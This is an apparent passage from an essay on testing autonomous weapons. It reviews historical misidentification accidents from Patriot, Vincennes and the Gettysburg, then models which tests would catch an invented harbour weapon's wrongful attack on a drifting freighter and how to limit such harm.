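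The launcher problem would have been easy to find. The operating mode, the launcher's status and the presence of a threat track each had two possible states, so there were only eight combinations. A crew could have run through them on a simulator in a morning, predicting each time what Patriot would do. But the arrangement was a hasty repair, and nobody seems to have tested whether the officers using it understood it.

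The false track was harder to foresee. Ding explains that when Patriot radars operated close together and followed the same aircraft, their pulses could produce "ghost tracks" of missiles that did not exist, and he thinks this would have been difficult to uncover during development. A test with one battery could not have revealed it. At least one operational test of Patriot used only one battery at a time, because the testers had only one flight simulator. The Army sent up to 40 fire units to the war and its allies sent 22, so it would have been reasonable to ask for a trial with several radars side by side, even if nobody had predicted ghost tracks.

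The two shootdowns also give a rough error rate. Patriot fired wrongly at 2 aircraft in about 41,000 sorties, or 1 in 20,500. It also engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, and the board judged eight of these engagements successful and the ninth probably so. Of the 11 engagements by US units, 2, or 18%, destroyed friendly aircraft, although the other figures would look excellent in a test report. At 1 error in 20,500 passages, the harbour weapon would attack two or three innocent ships in a year with 50,000 passages.

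The error rate also depends on what counts as a trial. If each of about 60 fire units had observed every sortie, there would have been about 2.5 million observations, or one error per 1.2 million. Patriot would then have met a limit of one in a million, despite killing three friendly airmen in a month. The harbour limit avoids this problem because it counts each passage once, however many times the weapon's sensors detect the ship.

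### The airliner that was climbing

On 3 July 1988, the US cruiser *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people on board. The crew had mistaken the airliner for an Iranian F-14 fighter. Unlike Patriot, the ship's Aegis combat system had supplied largely correct data. According to Ding's account of the official Fogarty report, Aegis showed that the aircraft was climbing, but crew members reported that it was descending towards them.

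The error has several possible explanations. The display gave the altitude but not whether it was rising or falling, so operators had to compare readings from different times, in their heads or on paper. Someone may have read the aircraft's shrinking distance as its altitude. A change in track numbers may also have confused them. The airliner began as track 4474, but another American ship had entered it as track 4131. Aegis may have kept the second number for the airliner and given 4474 to a US Navy aircraft that was landing on a carrier far away. Anyone who then checked track 4474 would have got information about the Navy aircraft, which was descending.

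Nobody appears to have predicted this mistake, but there had been warnings about both the display and the tests. Matt Jaffe, an engineer at the company that built Aegis, had served on ships with similar systems in the Vietnam War. In the 1970s he argued for the display to show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, but he lost the argument. Congress's General Accounting Office found that crews in Aegis trials could guess the direction, timing and type of the simulated attacks. For example, threats came only from a predictable area, and other aircraft left just before a test began. The office published its report three weeks after the shootdown but had finished its interviews in March 1988, so hindsight can't have shaped what people said.

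The tests needed a trial with no attack, because a crew that always knows when an attack will come never has to decide whether there is one. Testers could have told a tired crew to expect fighters, shown them a climbing airliner and counted how often they wrongly reported that it was descending. In some runs, testers could also have changed the airliner's track number halfway through.

Investigators at the time largely blamed "scenario fulfillment", in which people under stress fit what they see to the attack they expect. Later researchers have put more weight on overload and awkward displays. The disagreement affects whom to blame and what to repair, but the same test would have exposed either cause.

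### Mink, herring and whales

Underwater sensors have also produced many false contacts, though the evidence is patchier. In the years after a Soviet submarine ran aground near Sweden's Karlskrona naval base in October 1981, Swedish hydrophones detected many sounds that analysts considered typical of submarines. By the mid-1990s, Swedish investigators had concluded that swimming mink had made some of them. The biologists Magnus Wahlberg and Håkan Westerberg traced others to herring, which release streams of gas bubbles.

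As with the two-label weapon, the reference answers were wrong, so more recordings of the same kind would not have exposed the mistake. Analysts had learned what a submarine sounded like partly from contacts that nobody had seen. The navy could have recorded local animals and checked whether analysts could tell them from submarines. This was feasible in the 1980s, but someone would first have had to suspect that a fish could sound like a machine.

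The problem persisted in Sweden. In 2016 its defence minister said that a signal important to a 2014 submarine hunt had come from a Swedish source. The armed forces still maintained, based on other evidence, that a foreign submarine had been there.

In the Falklands war of 1982, British ships and helicopters attacked many sonar contacts with torpedoes and depth charges. After the first days of the campaign, Argentina had only one submarine on patrol near the islands, the *San Luis*, and it came home undamaged, so most of the contacts must have been false. According to crew members, some of the torpedoes hit whales. On 8 May the *San Luis* fired a torpedo at a contact that its crew took for a submarine. They heard an explosion, but the British reported no damage to any submarine.

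These attacks can't provide a false alarm rate for sonar, because crews fired at contacts they knew were doubtful. They did so because a missed submarine might have sunk an aircraft carrier, and in an area with few neutral vessels that may have been the right choice. A peacetime test could have measured how often whales, wrecks and the seabed produced convincing echoes in the shallow water around the islands. The Royal Navy had trained mainly to hunt Soviet submarines in the North Atlantic.

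### The *Gettysburg* and the Kuwait shootdowns

In December 2025 the US Navy released its investigation of a more recent case. A year earlier, in the Red Sea, the cruiser *Gettysburg* had fired two missiles at F/A-18 jets returning to the carrier *Harry S. Truman*. One missile hit a jet after both crew members had ejected, and the other passed one or two aircraft lengths behind a second jet. The *Gettysburg* also uses Aegis. Its crew had mistaken the jets for anti-ship cruise missiles, which Houthi forces in Yemen were firing at the carrier's group that night.

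The crew had tagged the jets as "unknown" instead of "friendly", according to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025). They believed that all friendly aircraft had landed and that their IFF and Link 16, the data network that shares the positions of friendly forces, were working. But Link 16 had been unreliable for weeks and had failed for about three hours that evening, and the IFF had been failing intermittently. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the people on watch did not know the IFF was not working.

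People on the ship knew about the faults, but not everyone who needed to know did. A simple check would have revealed the IFF failure that night. Before each recovery of aircraft, the cruiser's crew could have interrogated one jet whose identity and position they already knew, and treated the system as broken if no reply came. After the Tornado was lost, the head of RAF Strike Command recommended a similar check after every take-off.

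Longer exercises would also have helped. The *Gettysburg* had operated with the carrier's group on only seven of the 45 days before the shootdown. One official complained to investigators that the group never had a chance to learn from its joint training because it had to keep moving down a list of tasks. The Navy's summary, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), attributes the accident to poor training, weak backup among the crew and a lack of cohesion, and does not mention software. But a senior officer told The War Zone that the IFF problem affected ships across the fleet, and another said the Navy had since spent over $55 million correcting faults in Aegis.

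On 2 March 2026, local time, Kuwaiti forces shot down three American F-15E fighters during the war with Iran. All six crew members survived, according to CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026). Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* reports that people familiar with the matter suspected a Kuwaiti fighter, which would have had a human pilot. MEAWW's *Trump reveals US Patriot missiles downed 3 American F-15 jets over Kuwait* reports that President Trump blamed Patriot missiles. The incident shows that such mistakes still happen, but it can't support any conclusion about testing until investigators publish what the shooter's sensors showed.

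The drone-boat accidents of 2025 involved autonomous vessels but no decision to attack. The Russian drone that killed three people in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026 is closer to a case of a weapon acting alone. But no test record seems to be public, so nobody outside Russia can compare the attack with what the drone's developers knew.

### Known, findable or visible only in hindsight

| Fault | Evidence before the accident | Group |
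|---|---|---|
| Patriot classified aircraft as missiles | Operational tests had shown it | Known |
| IFF was unreliable before the Patriot shootdowns | Many exercises had shown it | Known |
| IFF and Link 16 were failing on the *Gettysburg* | Crew members had noticed repeated failures | Known, but not to those on watch |
| Readying a Patriot launcher made it fire | The arrangement was only days old | Findable on a simulator |
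| Patriot radars produced ghost tracks | No clear public warning | Findable only with several radars together |
| The *Vincennes* crew misread a climb as a descent | An engineer had objected to the display | Findable in a realistic trial |
| Swedish analysts took animals for submarines | Nobody had confirmed the source of many sounds | Findable by recording animals |
| An F/A-18 was near the point where an interceptor searched for a false track | None | Visible only in hindsight |

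The last row describes a coincidence. No test plan would have included that particular jet at that moment, but one could have included false tracks, and preventing those would also have prevented the coincidence. Hawley gives another example of hindsight. An Army board recommended reprimanding the officer who had ordered the launchers to ready, because he had not stopped the engagement after the missile launched. Hawley thinks this was unfair because the officer had done what he was trained to do.

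In a 1992 paper warning the Army about relying on automation, he predicted that crews would trust the system too much. He says an investigator later told him that the paper had predicted everything that happened to Patriot in 2003. That claim deserves some caution, because nothing he reports from the paper describes ghost tracks or the launcher order, so a tester could not have used it to design those two trials.

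Important warnings are also easier to pick out after an accident. Suppose testers file 100 warnings about a weapon and two of them later match accidents. Investigators will find those two and conclude that the accidents were predictable, though an official who read all 100 beforehand could not have known which two mattered. This is a fair defence of the official when the warnings were vague or minor, but not in the case of Patriot's misclassification of aircraft, which would have been near the top of any list sorted by severity.

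Scholars disagree about how much testing can prevent. According to the theory of "normal accidents", complex systems whose parts affect one another quickly will sometimes fail in ways that nobody can anticipate. Hawley applies the term to the Patriot shootdowns. Ding accepts that it may fit the ghost tracks but argues that most of Patriot's identification problems were well known. He blames a development process in which users try the software only when it is too late to change the design. His cases were chosen to test that theory, and all but one are accidents, so they can't show how often late user testing causes no harm. But he seems right about the Tornado, because that accident repeated an earlier test result and so is hard to call unforeseeable.

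More trials would not have helped with the known faults, because the missing step was to act on the results. An earlier Patriot failure shows this even more clearly. In 1991 a timing error that grew while the computer was running caused a battery in Saudi Arabia to miss an Iraqi missile, which killed 28 American soldiers. Ding reports that specialists knew about the error and had written a repair, but gave it low priority because they did not expect crews to run the system for so long without restarting it. The harbour weapon will run for months, so its bench tests should also run for months.

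Even after 2003, the Army struggled to act on its test results. In tests of new Patriot software meant to correct the faults, fratricides and the conditions that lead to them were still "all-too-frequent", according to Hawley. The request to release the software mostly left out the problems with operators and training.

### How much carries over to a weapon acting alone

Patriot's crews could have held fire, but Hawley argues that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automatic. If he is right, the faults in Patriot's classification apply almost unchanged to a weapon without a crew. Like Patriot, the harbour weapon could have criteria that are too broad, treat a missing radio identity as a sign of attack, or make errors because of a neighbouring weapon.

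The lessons from display faults apply less directly to autonomous weapons. A computer can easily compare two altitudes, so a fully automatic Aegis would probably not have concluded that the airliner was descending. This counts in favour of autonomy, although the computer might still have fired if its criteria for a hostile aircraft had been as broad as Patriot's. The change of track number would be just as dangerous in an automatic system, unless its engineers had programmed a check. Testers of the harbour weapon should renumber ships while the base is relaying their identities, and confirm that no identity moves to the wrong vessel.

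Human decisions do not guarantee safety either. CNA (2018), an American research organisation, found that misidentification caused about half of the civilian casualties that US forces inflicted in Afghanistan, including girls whom soldiers mistook for armed men because the girls were cutting grass with sickles. A navy should therefore measure how often its patrol crews misidentify vessels instead of assuming that the crews set a high standard.

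The Defense Science Board recommended giving Patriot operators more control, which only helps if they have a reliable link to the weapon. After the second shootdown, the Air Force went further and let Patriot fire only with its specific permission, which in practice took the system out of combat. This did no harm only because Iraq launched no more ballistic missiles. Permission to fire can't be withdrawn from a weapon that nobody can contact, so such a weapon needs narrower criteria for engaging targets from the start.

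People can also interrupt a series of mistakes, though often too slowly. During the *Gettysburg* incident, someone radioed "Stop shooting at us", but the officer in charge of the watch did not order a ceasefire for almost five minutes. A freighter's crew could not call the harbour weapon. If the weapon misclassified one ship because of its propeller, it would probably misclassify the next ship with a similar propeller.

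The navy could limit the damage by making the weapon disarm itself after one shot until a person has reviewed the recording. This would add little risk in peacetime. If attackers come independently, and once every two years on average, the chance that another arrives within a day is about 1 in 700. But an enemy who knew the rule could send two together, so the base would still need its patrol boats.

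## Would the tests have caught it? One ship in innocent passage, step by step

Investigators of real accidents had to work out afterwards which tests might have revealed the fault. The case here is invented and its probabilities are known, so we can calculate the chance that each test would have found the fault. A foreign freighter loses power in the harbour approach, drifts towards the naval base, restarts its engine and turns sharply. The weapon classifies it as an attacker and fires. The attack is wrongful because a ship in distress is still in passage.

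### From the engine room to the torpedo

The freighter is heading for port at night when its generators fail and its propeller stops. The hydrophones are working correctly but have nothing to record. After five minutes of silence, the tracking software deletes the contact. The freighter still transmits its radio identity on emergency power, but the weapon no longer has a sonar track to match it to. A 1.5-knot current carries the drifting ship about 700 metres towards the base in 15 minutes.

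The crew then restarts the main engine. Large marine diesels start on compressed air, which some submarines also use to push torpedoes out of their tubes. The recognition model has no recordings of an engine restarting nearby, and it labels the burst of air as a torpedo launch.

The captain orders full power and a hard turn to avoid a breakwater. The propeller churns up bubbles, and the model labels the noise as a running torpedo. An echo from the breakwater reaches the hydrophones from a different direction, so the tracking software treats it as a separate object. As the ship turns, this object seems to move towards the base.

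A single engine restart has now led the weapon to register both a launch and a torpedo running towards the base, which is the evidence that the four-label specification requires for an attack.

Suppose the tracking software loses such a ship 80% of the time, and the restart then produces both pieces of false evidence half the time. The weapon would fire in 40% of cases. If the whole situation occurs on 1 passage in 5,000, the weapon would make 8 wrongful attacks per 100,000 passages, or 4 a year, which is 80 times the limit. If engineers improved only the tracking, so that it lost a tenth as many ships, the rate would still be 8 times the limit.

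Real traffic suggests that 1 in 5,000 is plausible. Delaware Currents (2025), a news site, counted 147 cases over 11 years in which large ships on the Delaware River lost propulsion, power or steering. Nearly 28,000 ships arrived in that time, so there was one failure for every 190 arrivals, or one for about every 380 passages if each ship also left. For the assumed rate to hold, about one failure in 13 would have to end with a drift towards the base, a restart and a sharp turn.

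### What each test would have revealed

The chance that *n* random passages include at least one wrongful attack is 1 − (1 − 0.00008)ⁿ. Each staged trial, in which testers recreate the situation, has a 40% chance of revealing the fault.

| Trials | Chance of revealing the fault |
|---|---|
| 1,000 random passages (a week) | 7.7% |
| 3,000 random passages (22 days) | 21% |
| 30,000 random passages (219 days) | 91% |
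| About 37,400 random passages (nine months) | 95% |
| 10 staged trials, if someone has listed the situation | 99.4% |
| 10 staged trials, with a 70% chance that someone lists it | 70% |

A legal review would find nothing wrong with the specification, because it treats a ship in distress correctly. But a ship's captain who read it might ask what happens when a vessel falls silent and starts again, and the testers would then add that situation to the list of trials.

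Next, testers run the model on recordings. A sealed set of 3,000 complete passages would have a 21% chance of revealing the fault. If testers use separate five-second clips instead, they might find the mislabelled burst of air, but not the lost track. And if the recording team discards every passage in which it lost contact with the ship, the sealed set can't reveal the fault.

Engineers could also search for failures in a simulator. In *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026) did this with software that drives commercial trucks. In their scenario, another vehicle cut in front of the truck while the simulator added errors to its perceived position. In 2,000 simulations with random errors, the truck never crashed. They then trained one program to choose errors that would cause a crash, which it did in 94.6% of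 300 runs. Another program, designed to find a wider range of likely failures, caused crashes in 3.1% of 300 runs.

These percentages measure how well the programs searched, not how often the truck would crash on a road. The more successful program also tended to find the same kind of failure repeatedly. For the harbour weapon, a similar search could vary the length of the drift, the timing of the restart and the angle of the turn. But Warner and colleagues chose the cut-in scenario beforehand, and someone would likewise have to program the simulator to include ships losing power and the sound of compressed air.

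Bench tests and range trials would probably miss the fault unless someone had planned a restart. Silent recording in the real approach could catch it without such a plan, and over 30,000 passages it would have a 91% chance of logging at least one decision to fire at a drifting ship. The car-safety standard ISO 21448 similarly combines tests of known hazardous situations with long road trials to look for unknown ones. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* reviewed ways to shorten the road trials and found none that could fully replace them.

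If the silent recording misses the fault, the red team may still find it. Together, 30,000 recorded passages and ten staged trials with a 70% chance of being listed would reveal the fault about 97% of the time. Most of that chance comes from the long recording, which a hurried navy might cut to a week. The recording is also much less likely to reveal rarer faults. If the situation occurred on only 1 passage in 50,000, the weapon would still make a wrongful attack every two and a half years, eight times the limit. But the chance that 30,000 passages would reveal the fault would fall to 21%, while the chance for the staged trials would remain 70%.

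### Whether anyone lists the situation

Once the situation is on the list, running more trials adds little. Doubling the staged trials from 10 to 20 raises the overall chance of finding the fault by less than half a percentage point, while raising the chance of listing the situation from 70% to 85% adds about 15 points.

Some evidence supports a figure of 70%. *Measuring Hazard Identification* (Caseley, Guerra and Froome, 2006) compared the hazard lists of two contractors competing to supply the same British military equipment. It estimated from the overlap that each contractor had found between 48% and 67% of the hazards midway through the assessment, and 85% to 87.5% by the end. It also cites an earlier study of HAZOP, a standard method in which a team works through a design and asks what would happen if each part of the process deviated from its intended behaviour. In that study, HAZOP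 found 71% of the hazards that appeared in accident reports.

The estimates are probably too high for a situation as odd as the drifting freighter. Experienced people can miss even simple hazards. One contractor missed excessive vibration and the other inadequate ventilation.

Someone may also list the situation but dismiss it as minor. By the end, both contractors had found 35 of the same hazards, but they agreed on the severity of only 23. Two of the others were rated negligible in one list and catastrophic in the other, though differences between the designs explained some of the disagreement. If planners staged only 80% of the situations on the list, the chance of finding the harbour fault would fall from 70% to 56%.

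The method used to list possible failures also matters. No component of the weapon broke in the freighter case, so a list of component failures would omit it. Leveson (2026), in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, argues that HAZOP and other common methods rely on assumptions about what causes accidents that are no longer complete. System-Theoretic Process Analysis, which the red team used, would at least prompt someone to ask when the command to fire might be given wrongly.

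AI can lengthen the list. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026) proposes using AI agents to write unusual test scenarios, because describing a whole system and its surroundings takes considerable effort. But *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) found that the thoroughness of hazard analyses varied more than threefold between models from five vendors. Repeated runs of the same model were usually about as thorough as each other, so a navy would probably gain more by trying a different model than by running the same one again.

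Accident records are easier to use as a source. Marine Exchange of Southern California's *History of Accidents* (2026) lists between 8 and 19 propulsion incidents a year from 2017 to 2025, in a category that includes ships that lost propulsion and then regained it. A tester who read a few such reports would probably list the freighter's situation.

The records also help testers stage it realistically. *Loose Wire on Containership Dali Leads to Blackouts*, from the US transport accident investigator, the NTSB, explains how the ship lost propulsion and steering near a Baltimore bridge in March 2024 and swung into one of its piers, killing six highway workers. The NTSB found that the ship blacked out twice, the second time because a pump supplying fuel to two generators had not restarted automatically after the first blackout. A harbour trial with one short power cut would not reproduce that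 sequence. If the weapon fired in only 5% of staged trials instead of 40%, ten trials would have only a 40% chance of revealing the fault.

### The same attack with a different cause

The most useful test depends on the cause. Suppose the specification required the weapon to attack any unidentified vessel that speeds up towards the base. Like the two-label weapon, it could then fire at the freighter and still pass every trial, so somebody has to compare the specification with the law.

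If a ferry driven by water jets enters service a month after the weapon's approval, no recording made before the approval could include it. Testers can still estimate how much unfamiliar traffic to expect, using a method that *Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026) applies to machine learning. They divide the number of categories that appear exactly once in a sample by the size of the sample. If 45 kinds of passage appear once each among 3,000 passages, about 1.5% of future passages will be of kinds missing from the sample, or 750 a year.

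The estimate assumes that future traffic resembles the sample, so it would not predict a new ferry service. It also depends on how finely testers divide the traffic. If they use broad categories such as "cargo ship", almost nothing will seem to be missing.

The rate in ordinary traffic doesn't matter if the provocation is deliberate. Someone might sabotage a freighter's engine and play a recorded torpedo launch beside it. Only a red team that thinks of this trick is likely to find the fault before an enemy does. In June, Senator Gallego asked the Pentagon how it was guarding against foreign manipulation designed to make autonomous weapons harm civilians or fire on friendly forces. He also asked if it had assessed whether adversaries want to use such incidents to undermine American access to bases in allied countries.

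A software update can introduce the fault after testing has finished. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* reports that Pentagon guidance that took effect on 8 September requires people to review and approve AI-generated changes to safety-critical functions. A reviewer might notice a change that shortens the time before the tracking software deletes a silent ship. But reading code doesn't show how a retrained model will label a burst of compressed air, so testers should replay the staged recordings through every new version.

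Finally, suppose an officer must approve each attack but habitually presses "yes". *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites earlier research in which people made more errors of excessive trust when their automated aid was consistently accurate. In the paper's own experiment, 236 cadets at the US Military Academy identified a military target, received advice and could change their answer. The cadets were less prone to excessive trust than members of the public with a similar background. That is encouraging, but a 12-minute survey can't show what an officer will do after months of correct reports.

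| Cause | Outside review of the specification | Recorded and silent passages | Staged trials and red-teaming | Unannounced trials with crews | Unarmed listening after approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engine restart | No | Probably, with 30,000 passages | Yes, if listed | Only if staged | Yes |
| Wrong definition of attack | Yes, unless reviewers share the error | No | Only if judged by the law | No | Only if judged by the law |
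| Unfamiliar ship | No | Partly, by withholding known types from training | Partly | No | Yes |
| Deliberate provocation | No | No | Yes, if the team thinks of the trick | No | No |
| Software update | No | Only if repeated | Only if repeated | Only if repeated | Yes, if it lasts long enough |
| Approval by habit | No | No | No | Yes | No |

Two of these causes could get past every measure. One is a trick that the red team hasn't thought of and that never occurs in ordinary traffic. The other is a wrong definition that the lawyers, testers and red team all accept. An update could also get past them if the navy installed it during an alert and armed the weapon immediately.

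### Limiting the harm if testing missed the fault

Suppose the navy fields the weapon with the engine-restart fault still in it. The navy can limit the harm without knowing about the fault, but most limits also weaken the defence. An average of ten real attackers come in 20 years, and the weapon stops 75% of them. The table compares five limits, using the assumptions below it.

| Limit | Wrongful attacks | Attackers stopped out of 10 |
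|---|---|---|
| None | 4 a year | 7.5 |
| Abstain when a contact has no history | 0.4 a year | 4.5 |
| Disarm when a ship reports a power failure | 0.8 a year | 7.4 |
| Arm only during alerts | 0.04 a year | 3.8 |
| Require an officer's confirmation | 0.4 a year | 6.8 |
| Withdraw the weapon after the first near miss or attack | 0.5 on average before withdrawal | 7.3 |

With the abstention rule, the weapon would label any vessel that first appears inside the approach "unknown". Suppose this prevents 90% of the wrongful attacks. The weapon would also hold fire against a submarine that had approached undetected and was about to attack. If 40% of attackers first appear inside the approach, the weapon would stop only 4.5 out of 10 attackers.

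Warning ships to keep away is little help to a ship that has no power. A warning from the ship to the base is more useful. If crews report 80% of these failures in time for the base to disarm the weapon, wrongful attacks fall from four a year to 0.8. At the Delaware rate, there would be about 131 failures a year. Disarming the weapon for an hour each time would leave it off for 1.5% of the year, which does little harm unless an enemy fakes a report just before attacking.

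Narrowing the operating envelope reduces wrongful attacks the most. If the navy arms the weapon only during alerts, when 500 harmless ships pass each year, it can expect 0.04 wrongful attacks a year, just under the limit of 0.05. But the weapon would be useless against a surprise attack. If half of all attacks came without warning, it would stop only 3.8 out of 10 attackers. If the triggering situation were ten times as common in alert traffic, wrongful attacks would rise to 0.4 a year.

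Human confirmation keeps the weapon available all year, as long as the cable works. If officers reject 90% of the wrongful requests but also 10% of the correct ones, the weapon would carry out 0.4 wrongful attacks a year and stop 6.8 attackers out of 10. It could stop fewer because of the delay while an officer decides, especially if the attacker has another torpedo ready.

Officers might reject more of the correct requests than that. *Black Box Warfare* (2026) gave 2,015 Israeli military personnel a close replica of a real targeting aid. According to the abstract quoted in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), they tended to distrust its advice, especially when an attack risked heavy collateral damage, though features that explained the advice reduced the distrust. The Australian Army Research Centre also found in realistic simulations that people may ignore an AI system's information.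 Both results suggest that undue distrust is a danger as well as habitual approval, and that crews should train with correct requests as well as false ones.

Confirmation also has to mean that the weapon holds fire if nobody answers. NDTV reports that the revised American targeting doctrine describes future systems in which "AI initiates actions with human monitoring". Under that arrangement, the attack could go ahead because an officer was distracted or a cable broke, but an enemy couldn't disable the weapon by cutting the cable.

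The last limit is to withdraw the weapon after a near miss. In the less crash-prone search by Warner and colleagues, 300 runs produced nine collisions and ten near misses, in which the vehicles came within 1.5 seconds of colliding. For the harbour weapon, a near miss could mean losing a ship's track and nearly classifying the restart as an attack. If this happened every time the weapon lost the track but didn't fire, near misses and wrongful attacks would each occur four times a year. If the navy withdrew the weapon after whichever came first, it would have a 50% chance of discovering the fault before the weapon sank a ship.

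During a six-month repair, the port would face an average of 0.25 attackers without the weapon, which would have stopped about 0.19 of them. Repeated withdrawals would leave the port without the weapon for longer, and an enemy could provoke near misses to keep it out of service. The navy would also have to read the logs promptly, since the first event would come after about six weeks on average.

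Combining abstention with confirmation would reduce wrongful attacks to 0.04 a year and stop about four attackers out of 10, if officers still rejected 90% of the wrongful requests that got past the abstention rule. They might do worse, because in some of those cases the software would have wrongly joined the restarted ship to another vessel's track, and the officer would see a plausible history on the screen. To avoid the same mistake, the officer would need a different source of information, such as a camera or a radio call to the ship.
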